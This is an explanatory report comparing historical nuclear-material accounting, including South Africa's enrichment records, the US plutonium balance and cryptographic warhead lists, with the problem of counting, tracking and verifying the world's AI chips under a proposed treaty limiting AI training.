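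Inspectors would take samples at several dozen points and use a computer model of the core to convert the results into an amount of plutonium. Fetter expected an accuracy of about 10 per cent if the owner supplied complete and genuine details of the reactor. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) puts the error of such sampling methods at 1 to 5 per cent, with several hundred samples. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) proposed using the waste from plutonium separation as further evidence.

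Even with better sampling, an owner could understate its plutonium by overstating its tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the power of warheads. Some reactors, especially those that use heavy water, can make either material, and the core samples show only the total number of neutrons.

### Traces in enrichment plants

An inventory of enriched uranium is harder to reconstruct. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 per cent to about 3 per cent for reactor fuel or 93 per cent for weapons, and leaves behind depleted uranium, known as tails. The quantity of tails doesn't show what the plant produced, because by Fetter's calculation a tonne of tails could be left over from making either 220 kilograms of reactor fuel or 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium.

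The composition of the tails may show whether a plant enriched uranium to weapons grade or made reactor fuel. Natural uranium contains a little uranium-234, and enriching to weapons grade leaves slightly less of it in the tails than making reactor fuel does. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in the tails is then 10 to 12 per cent higher.

That difference is easy to measure but also easy to confuse with natural variation in the ore, whose uranium-234 content can vary by more than 10 per cent. Inspectors would therefore need samples of the original ore or the enriched product. A plant that made fuel and weapons material at the same time would leave tails with an intermediate ratio. Uranium recovered from used reactor fuel adds further isotopes, and Fetter cites evidence that the Soviet Union enriched such uranium.

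An owner could also hide the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. Producing a tonne of weapons-grade uranium leaves about 180 tonnes of tails, so a large programme would be hard to hide this way, but producing 100 kilograms leaves only 18 tonnes.

*Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021), published nearly three decades after Fetter's paper, still described enriched uranium as lacking established forensic methods. It cites an uncertainty of plus or minus 120 tonnes in estimates of past production, which it equates to 5,000 weapons, or 24 kilograms each. It proposes measuring the radiation damage that uranium causes in PTFE, a plastic, inside enrichment equipment.

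### South Africa opens its records

According to VERTIC (2021), a verification research organisation, South Africa is the only country where inspectors have tried to verify how much material an enrichment programme outside international safeguards had produced. South Africa had built six nuclear devices and the uranium core for a seventh. In February 1990 its president ordered them dismantled, and by 6 September 1991 technicians had melted down the uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. Ten days later the government signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Its first declaration, in October, listed its nuclear material but did not mention the weapons.

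The inspectors first calculated a balance of uranium-235. The amount that entered an enrichment plant should equal the total amount in the enriched product and the tails. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported "apparent discrepancies" in the balances of both enrichment plants, a pilot plant that had made the weapons uranium and a larger one that made reactor fuel.

Poor bookkeeping was a plausible cause. The pilot plant's managers had measured the enriched uranium carefully, but they had no formal programme for measuring the depleted uranium, which they considered nearly worthless. They had also been unwilling to stop production to measure what was inside the equipment. Electricity records, which could have provided a separate check, went back only to 1980, two years after the plant began making highly enriched uranium.

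Despite the discrepancies, the inspectors found "no evidence" that South Africa's lists of material and facilities were incomplete. They had visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari desert, and found no evidence of nuclear testing. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme, which had dug two shafts at Vastrap for underground tests but abandoned the site without conducting one. The finding about testing was therefore accurate, but the inspectors had published a favourable report on the country's nuclear material without describing the weapons programme that had used it.

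After the disclosure, the inspectors went through many thousands of operating records and examined particular production runs and shutdowns in detail. South African officials also gave them technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the pilot plant. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the pilot plant's discrepancy was now within the normal uncertainty of such records, and that the plant could have made about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared. Neither report gives the size of the discrepancy in kilograms. The inspectors had given the fuel plant's discrepancy a lower priority and had not yet resolved it.

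The evidence about the weapons themselves was more uneven. Inspectors matched the amount of highly enriched uranium that the Atomic Energy Corporation had sent to Armscor, the state arms company, with the amount returned. They also compared the identification numbers on surviving weapon parts with the log books kept during construction. But nobody had recorded the dismantling of the first device's components, or the natural and depleted uranium that went into experimental devices. Officials acting on de Klerk's orders finished destroying the programme's documents in the week before his announcement.

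Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, draws on his experience as an inspector in South Africa, Iraq and Libya. He thinks the IAEA was well able to account for South Africa's nuclear material, but not to verify the weapons' development and destruction. His first lesson for future cases is not to destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly. The IAEA's team had itself recommended destroying the remaining archive after three months.

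Later accounts do not fully agree on why the figures improved. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014) attributes the 1993 result to counting previously unreported uranium from the weapons. The IAEA's report says instead that this uranium was already under safeguards when the agreement took effect, and that the estimated production was consistent with the original declaration. Sokolski, in *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing* (2014), describes a continuing debate between analysts who trust South African officials and those who worry about the discrepancies.

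The IAEA's statement for 2010, 19 years after South Africa's first declaration, was the first to list the country among those where the agency had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. Part of the delay was legal, because the IAEA drew this conclusion only for countries that had accepted an additional inspection agreement, which South Africa did in 2002. Even so, this was an unusually easy case, because one plant had made all the weapons uranium in about 12 years and the government wanted inspectors to believe its declaration.

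### The American plutonium balance

The United States had far more money and staff for nuclear accounting than South Africa, but its records did not balance either. In 1996 the U.S. Department of Energy published a history of all the plutonium the government had produced, acquired, used and lost since 1944. The table uses the department's figures to show the balance to September 1994.

| Plutonium, 1944–1994 | Tonnes |
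|---|---|
| Produced or acquired | 111.4 |
| Used in nuclear tests and wartime bombs | −3.4 |
| Discarded as waste | −3.4 |
| Consumed in reactors, decayed or transferred | −2.4 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| Stock that should have remained | 102.3 |
| Stock reported | 99.5 |
| Unexplained difference | 2.8 |

The missing 2.8 tonnes of plutonium would be enough for 700 warheads at 4 kilograms each, or about 470 at 6 kilograms each. The real amounts per warhead are secret and vary by design, so these figures only illustrate the scale.

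The U.S. Department of Energy did not think that anyone had taken the plutonium. *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of its 1996 report, attributes the difference to causes such as plutonium stuck in equipment, unmeasured spills, uncertain measurements of waste and recording errors. About 68 per cent of the difference arose before the late 1960s, when measurements were less accurate. The sites that handled the most plutonium also had the largest differences, which fits accumulated small errors better than theft.

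Later cleanup supported this explanation. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944-2009* (2012) reports that workers recovered 0.4 tonnes while closing old facilities at Rocky Flats in Colorado and Hanford in Washington state. That reduced the unexplained difference to 2.4 tonnes. The department also raised its estimate of the plutonium in waste from 3.9 to 9.7 tonnes. It had written off only 7.8 tonnes as waste in its accounts, so the other 1.9 tonnes could explain most of the remaining 2.4 tonnes.

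But the waste estimates are themselves uncertain. In 2010 the Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* put the discarded plutonium at 12.7 tonnes. The department's later figure differs by 3 tonnes, more than the entire discrepancy the waste was supposed to explain.

An accounting gap can also conceal a theft. Sokolski states that at least 100 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium went from an American contractor to Israel's weapons programme in the 1960s. Charles Ferguson, writing in the same volume, calls the diversion "alleged".

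### From tonnes to warheads

Even a perfect plutonium balance would not give the number of warheads, because a reactor's output is measured by weight and the amount in each weapon varies. AI chips, by contrast, leave the factory as countable units. Estimating South Africa's arsenal from its material would have produced too high a number. Inspectors found about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium there, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on weapons history. At 24 kilograms per weapon, the figure used in the 2021 study of PTFE, that would have been enough for 16 weapons. South Africa had made six, plus the core for a seventh, because its simple design needed much more uranium per weapon.

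A total also doesn't show how much of the material is in intact warheads. The American declaration gave one figure, 66.1 tonnes, for the plutonium in the military stockpile and at the Pantex dismantlement plant. When Pantex takes a warhead apart and stores its plutonium on site, this figure stays the same. By 2009 it had risen to 67.7 tonnes, although Pantex had dismantled many warheads in the meantime.

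Inspectors in Russia could also measure the plutonium in storage and subtract it from the amount produced. The remainder would be in warheads or waste, or result from errors. If Russia had made as much plutonium as the United States, 103.4 tonnes, a 10 per cent error in the production estimate would equal about 2,600 warheads at 4 kilograms each. With the more optimistic error of 1 to 5 per cent, it would equal roughly 260 to 1,300 warheads. This would have been a clear improvement on the CIA's margin of 5,000 in 1992, but Russia's whole arsenal is now only about 5,400 warheads, including retired ones.

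Russia's own accounts of its weapons material may not be accurate enough to rule out hidden warheads. Sokolski's volume puts all the unaccounted-for American weapons material, including uranium, at nearly six tonnes, and assumes that the Russian amount is at least as large. Ferguson suspects that Russia's gaps may be greater because it remanufactures its warheads more often, so material passes through its plants more frequently. If inspectors found 2.8 tonnes of Russian plutonium missing, they could not tell from the accounts whether it was in 700 hidden warheads or in old pipes and waste tanks.

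Production records also reveal little about what happened to the warheads after 1991. A reactor core does not show whether the plutonium it made went into a warhead, or whether a plant later dismantled that warhead. Nuclear archaeology could set a limit on estimates of how many warheads Russia built, but it could not replace the missing counts of warheads delivered and destroyed.

### Sealing a warhead list

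Some researchers have proposed that a state commit to a complete list of its warheads before it is willing to let others read the list. It can do this with a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Other governments can't work out the document from the string, particularly if the state adds a secret random number to the document before hashing it. But if the state later produces an altered document, its hash will not match the original string.

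A single hash would force the owner to reveal the whole list at once. To avoid this, the owner can hash each entry separately, then keep hashing the results in pairs until one string remains. For a list of eight warheads, the owner could later reveal one entry and three intermediate hashes, and a foreign government could recalculate the final string from them. This would prove that the entry had been on the original list without revealing the other seven.

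*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) applies this method to North Korea, which might fear that a list of its nuclear sites would help an enemy bomb them. The paper divides a map of the country into 151,200 points. North Korea would seal an entry for every point, including those with nothing there, and then reveal sites one at a time as negotiations progressed. If the United States suspected an unlisted site, it could name the location and ask North Korea to open that entry. If the entry was empty, inspectors would have to visit the location.

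*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a system for tracking individual warheads. Each time a state moved, serviced or dismantled a warhead, it would send the other side a sealed entry with the date, location and operation. Each entry would contain the hash of the previous one for that warhead, so that the state could not rewrite the warhead's history.

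The state would also send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a hidden entry obeys agreed rules without revealing what it contains. A rule might require dismantlement at a designated plant, or a rail journey of between 72 and 80 hours. If a blizzard delayed the train by a day, the state could not produce the normal proof and would have to declare an exception and explain it. In tests, the prototype took about 37 minutes to prepare each proof, and the recipient could check it in under 25 milliseconds. At agreed intervals, each side could ask the other to open parts of selected entries.

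Some of this was already conceivable when the Soviet warheads were being moved. Perry and Zhukov note that in 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin proposed using cryptographic commitments to declare conventional forces in Europe. Russia could have committed to a list of its warheads in this way in 1991 without revealing where they were stored. That might also have eased the 1995 talks, which stalled over how to protect secret stockpile data. The commitment might not have stayed secure, because researchers have since broken some older hash functions. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining several functions, so that the commitment remains secure as long as one of them does.

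If Russia sealed a list today, it could no longer adjust that list to fit what inspectors later discovered. It could also seal its old production records, but inspectors could not tell from the seal whether someone had altered them beforehand. To match an entry to a physical warhead, inspectors would still need to find the warhead, confirm that it was real and check its tag.

A warhead that the owner leaves off the list is harder to detect. Perry and Zhukov would draw the entries from the databases that Russia and the United States already use to manage their warheads. They argue that falsifying these would be dangerous, because a state could lose track of its own weapons or be caught by foreign intelligence. But a state could keep an accurate database and never submit entries for some of the warheads in it. Suppose it has 4,400 warheads and seals a list of 4,000. Every entry and proof could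 be valid, and every challenge could succeed, because challenges can select only from the 4,000. As with any declaration, only outside evidence could reveal the other 400. If a foreign government found one of them, the owner would have difficulty explaining the omission, because it could not add the warhead to the sealed list afterwards.

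## Establishing how many AI chips exist before consolidating them

Some proposals for limiting AI would have governments gather AI chips in a few guarded places, much as Russia gathered Soviet warheads. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train an AI model. To enforce the ban, each country would find its AI chips and put them in declared data centres, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used.

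The draft lets people keep chips outside monitored facilities only up to a combined power of 16 H100-equivalents (H100e), which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips in monitored facilities would still belong to their owners, who could use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100e could mostly stay where they are, with added security, but clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move into a manageable number of sites.

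Each government would first have to find all the chips in its own country, including any that companies or individuals had failed to report. Other governments would then need confidence that it had not hidden any itself. Scher and colleagues worry most about the United States and China hiding chips from each other. As with Russia's warheads, checking that a government has declared all its chips requires an independent estimate of how many exist.

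### The world stock in 2026

Most public estimates of the stock come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025. Data centres need time to install new chips, so the equivalent of only 12 to 16 million H100s was probably running by then.

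The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million H100e were new that year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, updated in November 2026, the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, companies would sell another 33 million H100e in 2026, for a total of 53 million.

Adding up individual manufacturers gives a similar answer. Epoch AI expects Nvidia, the largest seller, to ship 23 million H100e in 2026 and China's Huawei to produce 880,000. Shipments of Google's TPU chips came to about 3 million in the second and third quarters. Adding the 20 million from earlier years makes 47 million, not counting Google's other two quarters or anything from Amazon and AMD. A reasonable estimate for the end of 2026 is therefore about 50 million H100e.

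Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates 90 per cent confidence intervals that extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. Applied to the whole stock, that would mean 33 to 75 million H100e. The real uncertainty should be smaller if the errors for different manufacturers have different causes, because they would then partly cancel out. Both calculations above rely on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weak evidence, as is the agreement between Arbatov's warhead total and the *Washington Post*'s.

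Nvidia's shipment figures have allowed one real test of outside estimates. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million from Nvidia's revenue and prices. Its combined estimate was 2 per cent too low, but its Blackwell estimate was 15 per cent too low. Since a Blackwell chip counts as more than two H100s, the error in computing power was larger than the error in the number of chips.

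Huang had said 6 million Blackwells because he was counting the two pieces of silicon inside each chip separately. A declaration would have to specify which unit it used, or inspectors might look for 3 million chips that never existed. It would also have to list chip models alongside H100e, because inspectors count objects but the treaty limits computing power. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e.

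### Wafers, packaging and memory

AI chips are easier to trace to their origin than warheads, because few factories can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, according to *If Anyone Builds It*, the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligence. Two or three of its plants probably make most AI chips. Two or three companies also dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor.

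An analyst could therefore start with silicon wafers, the discs on which factories print processors. Suppose a factory prints 60 processors on each wafer, 70 per cent of them work, and each finished chip uses two. A thousand wafers then yield 21,000 chips. If 80 per cent work, the total is 24,000. The manufacturer knows this percentage, but outsiders have to guess it. They also can't assume that every wafer is for AI chips, because phone processors are printed on the same kinds of wafer.

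Packaging, in which TSMC joins processors and memory into a finished chip, is a better place to count because ordinary phone chips don't use the same process. But when Epoch AI subtracted the needs of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon from the supply of wafers, packaging and memory, some of each was left unexplained. The remainder could be chips for other companies, unused capacity, warehouse stock or errors in the estimates. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38 per cent of the high-bandwidth memory supply was unexplained, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before new American export controls.

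Counting memory is a useful check on the number of AI chips because most powerful ones need a lot of it, but the count would miss some Chinese chips. Huawei reportedly planned to make 750,000 of a model called the Ascend 950PR in 2026, half of its expected total for the year. Epoch AI thinks this model uses a slower, more common kind of memory. Companies also stockpile memory, so it can go into chips a year or more after it was made. Huawei had enough foreign memory left from 2024 and 2025 for an estimated 430,000 chips in 2026.

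The manufacturers' records would be much better than outside estimates, but they might not identify the final customer. A teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies, although American export controls were meant to keep such parts from Huawei. TSMC's records could have listed the right number of wafers under the wrong buyer.

### Sales and customs records

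Sales records can partly show where chips went. Scher and colleagues want governments to collect several years of these records from chip designers and from companies that build servers, such as Dell and Supermicro. Inspectors could compare the records with what each owner declares. If Nvidia's records show 10,000 chips going to a company that declares 8,000, the company has to explain the other 2,000.

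The method weakens with each resale. The first buyer may be a server builder that sells to a distributor, which sells to a cloud company in another country. The records also contain ordinary mistakes. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that its ownership data counted some of the cloud company Oracle's chips twice, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5 per cent. If a government had made this mistake in a declaration, inspectors could have spent months searching for chips that did not exist.

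Customs records are independent of the sellers, but they are less precise. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) found that, for chips of all types, official imports and domestic production together account for only about half of what the United States uses. A likely reason is that many chips enter the country inside servers, phones and other products, which customs officers record under different headings.

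Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can still reveal possible smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because the two countries may classify or value the same goods differently. Foreign governments had even less evidence about the warheads that left Ukraine by train.

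### Data centres and power

Declarations by data-centre owners would quickly cover most of the stock. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The other 29 per cent was still equivalent to almost 6 million H100 chips.

A census of data centres would also miss chips that nobody had plugged in. If 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025 and only 12 to 16 million were running, 4 to 8 million were in transit, in warehouses or awaiting installation. Most were probably on their way to a known customer, but a company that wanted to hide chips could have claimed the same about them.

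Chinese data centres are harder to count from abroad. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of a chart of planned data centres because it had too little information. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, expresses hope that the US government has a credible secret estimate and argues for rules requiring companies to identify the customers who use their chips.

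Power use offers another check on declarations. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this to about 1.74 million H100 equivalents (range 1.25 to 2.19 million). The range is wide because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. At OpenAI's average, a 1.1-gigawatt site would hold about 1 million H100 equivalents, but Epoch AI estimates that a site of that size in New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses Amazon's chips, holds only about 700,000.

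An electricity meter would therefore help expose a data centre that declared half its chips, but not one that left out 5 per cent. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At OpenAI's average, half a million hidden H100e would need a little over half a gigawatt, which is small compared with the total but a lot of electricity for one site.

### Serial numbers

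A register of serial numbers could track individual chips, which totals can't do. The manufacturer would record each chip as it left the factory, and every later owner would report when it moved, broke or changed hands. Inspectors could then choose a few numbers at random and ask to see those chips.

Smugglers have already found a way to fool inspections that rely on serial-number labels. In written testimony to the House of Representatives' science committee, Gregory Allen described a December 2024 investigation by *The Information*, a technology news site. When smugglers heard that an inspection was coming, they copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached the copies to other equipment. An inspector who read only the labels would have concluded that every server was in place. A secure number inside the chip that inspectors could read electronically would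 be harder to copy.

Inspectors can also find fewer chips than records indicate. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 might have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) allows that none may have gone to China. Still, without import records, the inspectors would have had no reason to look for more than 86,000.

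### Chinese-made chips

No foreign company has sales records for the chips that Huawei designs and sells in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Some months earlier, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had called 800,000 for 2025 a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate at the time. Analysts' estimates of 2025 production therefore differed by at least a factor of two.

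Huawei's 1.5 million chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so they amount to only 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 2 per cent of the estimated world stock. A large error in this figure would barely change the world total, but it would matter much more to an American government checking a Chinese declaration. It would also be the hardest error for that government to find, because Huawei increasingly relies on Chinese factories and memory suppliers.

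### Older chips

Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google, and 2024 for other companies. Leaving out earlier chips makes little difference to the total, because sales have grown so fast that recent chips make up most of it. The data also don't subtract chips that have worn out or that owners have retired, usually after three to six years.

Older chips are weaker, but there are many of them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 148,000 A100s, the model before the H100, in February and March 2022 alone (range 113,000 to 191,000). Together these equal about 47,000 H100e. Each A100 therefore counts as about a third of an H100, and the draft treaty would let an owner keep about 50 A100s outside a monitored site.

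A retired chip, like a retired warhead, still works until someone destroys it. Companies, like the operators of South Africa's uranium plant, have less reason to keep good records of what they no longer value. An owner could declare that it had scrapped 10,000 A100s in 2025, and inspectors would have difficulty disproving it without a recycler's certificate.

### Resale

After a second-hand or grey-market sale, a chip's original sales record no longer shows who has it, even if nobody broke the law. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so traders there advertise them openly. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called its data patchy and probably unreliable, since traders may exaggerate their stock or advertise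 the same chips twice.

Epoch AI estimated how many smuggled chips had passed through this market from the number of traders and their likely sales. Its central estimate through 2025 was about 700,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The range is wide because the estimate multiplies two uncertain numbers, how many traders there are and how much each one sells.

### Smuggling

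Epoch AI also estimated smuggling from the point where chips leave the legal supply chain, using indictments and news reports. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips. The alleged cases through 2025 total almost 300,000 H100e. Some of those chips may never have reached China, but investigators have probably missed many others. Epoch AI assumed that they detect about a quarter of the trade, though it thought anything from 10 to 80 per cent was possible.

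Combining this method with the resale estimate gives 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two methods are not fully independent, because some chips may appear in both the diversion cases and the reports about traders.

Smuggled chips hardly affect the world total, because Nvidia recorded their sale to the first buyer, but they do affect the count for each country. China had bought legally or made about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025, and smuggled chips bring its total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million. If China declared 1.5 million, American analysts could not tell from these estimates whether it had declared all its chips or left out almost half.

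### What the missing chips could do

The CIA's 1992 estimate of Soviet warheads had a margin of error of about 17 per cent, which is narrower than the range Epoch AI usually gives for chips. If a baseline for AI chips were wrong by 17 per cent, an owner could hide 8.5 million of the estimated 50 million H100-equivalents without contradicting the baseline. With an error of 1 per cent, the owner could hide 500,000, and with an error of 0.1 per cent, 50,000.

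The time that hidden chips would need to train an AI model is:

time = total operations ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, often assumed to be about 40 per cent. At that rate, 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second each would perform 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. They would take 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days, to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is roughly the number used to train xAI's Grok 4 in the largest training run that Epoch AI lists.

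| Share of stock missed | H100e missed | Time to train Grok 4 | Time to reach the treaty limit of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 8,500,000 | 1.7 days | 5 minutes |
| 1% | 500,000 | 29 days | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 289 days | 14 hours |

The times in the table assume 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 is about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, performing 1,979 trillion operations a second according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so using them would halve these times. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, and a run five times the size of Grok 4's would take 500,000 hidden chips about 145 days.

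The 17 per cent row is unrealistic as a plan for cheating. The chips would have to work together, and 8.5 million H100e is six times the planned size of Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Tennessee. They would also belong to many owners, few of whom would want to break the treaty. Half a million H100e would still make a very large data centre, which satellites or electricity records might reveal. But 50,000 H100e is only half the size of xAI's Colossus 1 in September 2024, when it was the world's largest, according to Epoch AI.

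How accurate the baseline must be depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. To keep anyone from repeating Grok 4's training on hidden chips within a year, inspectors would have to account for all but about 40,000 H100e, or 0.08 per cent of a stock of 50 million. To keep a year's computing on hidden chips from exceeding the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, they would have to account for all but 79. No inventory of that size could be that accurate, so the treaty would need other ways of catching small violations.

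The same formula helps explain the allowance of 16 H100e. At 16-bit speed, that many chips would take about five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations and almost 2,500 years to train Grok 4. The allowance works only if owners can't link many such groups, since 100 linked groups would reach the limit in 18 days.

### Why the records are worth collecting early

Sales records from before an agreement are valuable because the people who made them had no reason to hide chips from inspectors. Nvidia records its sales to collect payment and report revenue, and the buyer keeps a copy for taxes and warranties. An owner that later wanted to understate how many chips it had would need to make its declaration match records that other companies already held. Once governments start negotiating limits, a buyer that wants to hide chips can order through a shell company or pay a distributor to leave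 its name off the paperwork.

Export controls have shown how quickly this can happen. In April 2025 the United States began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for sale to China under earlier rules. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between then and July. The memory stockpiling in late 2024 began before the new controls took effect. A treaty that put large groups of chips under foreign inspection would give owners a much stronger reason to act early.

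Scher and colleagues recommend that governments use their intelligence services and voluntary information exchanges to estimate how many chips each other has before the agreement takes effect. Companies could also seal their sales records now with the kind of hash that researchers have proposed for warhead lists, and reveal their customers' names only when a treaty required it.

A register started soon would capture an unusually large share of the stock. If 30 of the 50 million H100e were sold in 2026, a register begun that January would cover 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had built its warheads over four decades. But rapid growth also makes a baseline go out of date quickly. At 30 million H100e a year, or about 80,000 a day, counting two countries' chips six days apart could create a discrepancy of 1 per cent of the world stock.

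It is already too late to collect Chinese records that nobody had a reason to falsify. American export controls have given Chinese buyers a motive to conceal purchases since October 2022, and most of the world's AI chips were made later. The sales records of American cloud companies are probably much more reliable, so an early baseline would be less accurate for China, the country the United States most wants to check, than for the United States itself.

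### Tracking bills in the United States

Members of Congress have proposed tracking AI chips to stop smuggling, not to prepare for a treaty. Eight House members from both parties introduced the main bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would have required companies such as Nvidia to equip chips with location-verification technology before exporting them.

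A later version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025), would have allowed other methods, including regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site and certificates from an American company that still controlled the chips. It also listed "ping-based" checks, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one thousandth of a second means the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. Of these methods, inventories would come closest to a baseline declaration, because they would give a count as well as a location.

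The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to the vote-tracking site wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). Its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, then proposed adding a version to another bill. The text, dated 28 June, first directs officials to assess which mechanisms could reliably show that someone had diverted a chip (House Rules Committee, 2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a 15 July news item from Senator Banks's office, reported that senators planned to include the act in the annual defence bill, but that much about that bill was still undecided. The Chip Security Act had not become law at that point.

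The Senate passed the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to Congress Docket. The bill would reward and protect people who report export control violations to the Commerce Department. Informants could help make a count of chips more complete, because an employee may know about chips that the owner never registered.

The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks would let the United States approve more exports without losing track of the chips. That may be right, but the act would do much less to establish how many AI chips exist worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, where export rules would not apply. The act would also leave out Chinese-made chips and most chips already abroad when it took effect.

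## Checking that AI chips arrive, are destroyed and are not hidden

Once governments have a list of AI chips, they need to track those chips to a monitored site or a shredder, and search for unlisted chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives countries 120 days to consolidate their chips. It requires 14 days' notice and an escort for each transfer.

### Moving chips under seal

Suppose a company has to move 10,000 chips to a monitored data centre. Servers often hold eight chips each, so the load is 1,250 servers. Before the servers leave, inspectors compare the chips' serial numbers with the register, tag the servers and seal the crates. A second team at the destination checks the seals, counts the servers and reads the serial numbers again. If only 1,240 servers arrive, the inspectors will know that 80 chips are missing and can identify them by serial number. The warhead shipments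 had no such independent check, because the 12th Main Directorate handled both ends of the journey, and chip counts would have the same weakness if the owner's staff did all the counting.

The tags can be simple. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) mentions adhesive glitter and photographs. The glitter sets in a random pattern, which inspectors photograph, and they compare the photograph with the tag on arrival. Someone who broke the tag would find the pattern very hard to reproduce.

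An electronic check can identify the chip itself. Some chips, including the H100, contain a private key, a secret number that stays inside the chip. An inspector sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against a public record. The dead servers with copied labels that smugglers used in 2024 would fail this check because they could not sign the message.

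A government might still be able to steal the key. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns in its 2026 *Summary* of verification methods that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a key and using it to fake the chip's location. The attacker could copy the key into a cheap dummy, deliver the dummy and keep the real chip. Unlike a warhead, however, a chip can be tested by using it. Inspectors could disconnect the server from outside networks and time a large calculation on it. A dummy that performed like an H100 would be about as useful as an H100, so the owner would gain little from the swap.

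A chip could pass a speed test and still contain a hidden circuit that falsifies reports about its activity. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody knows how to examine the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, or how to prove that two chips are identical. This is a serious problem for monitoring what chips do after they arrive, but it doesn't affect the count.

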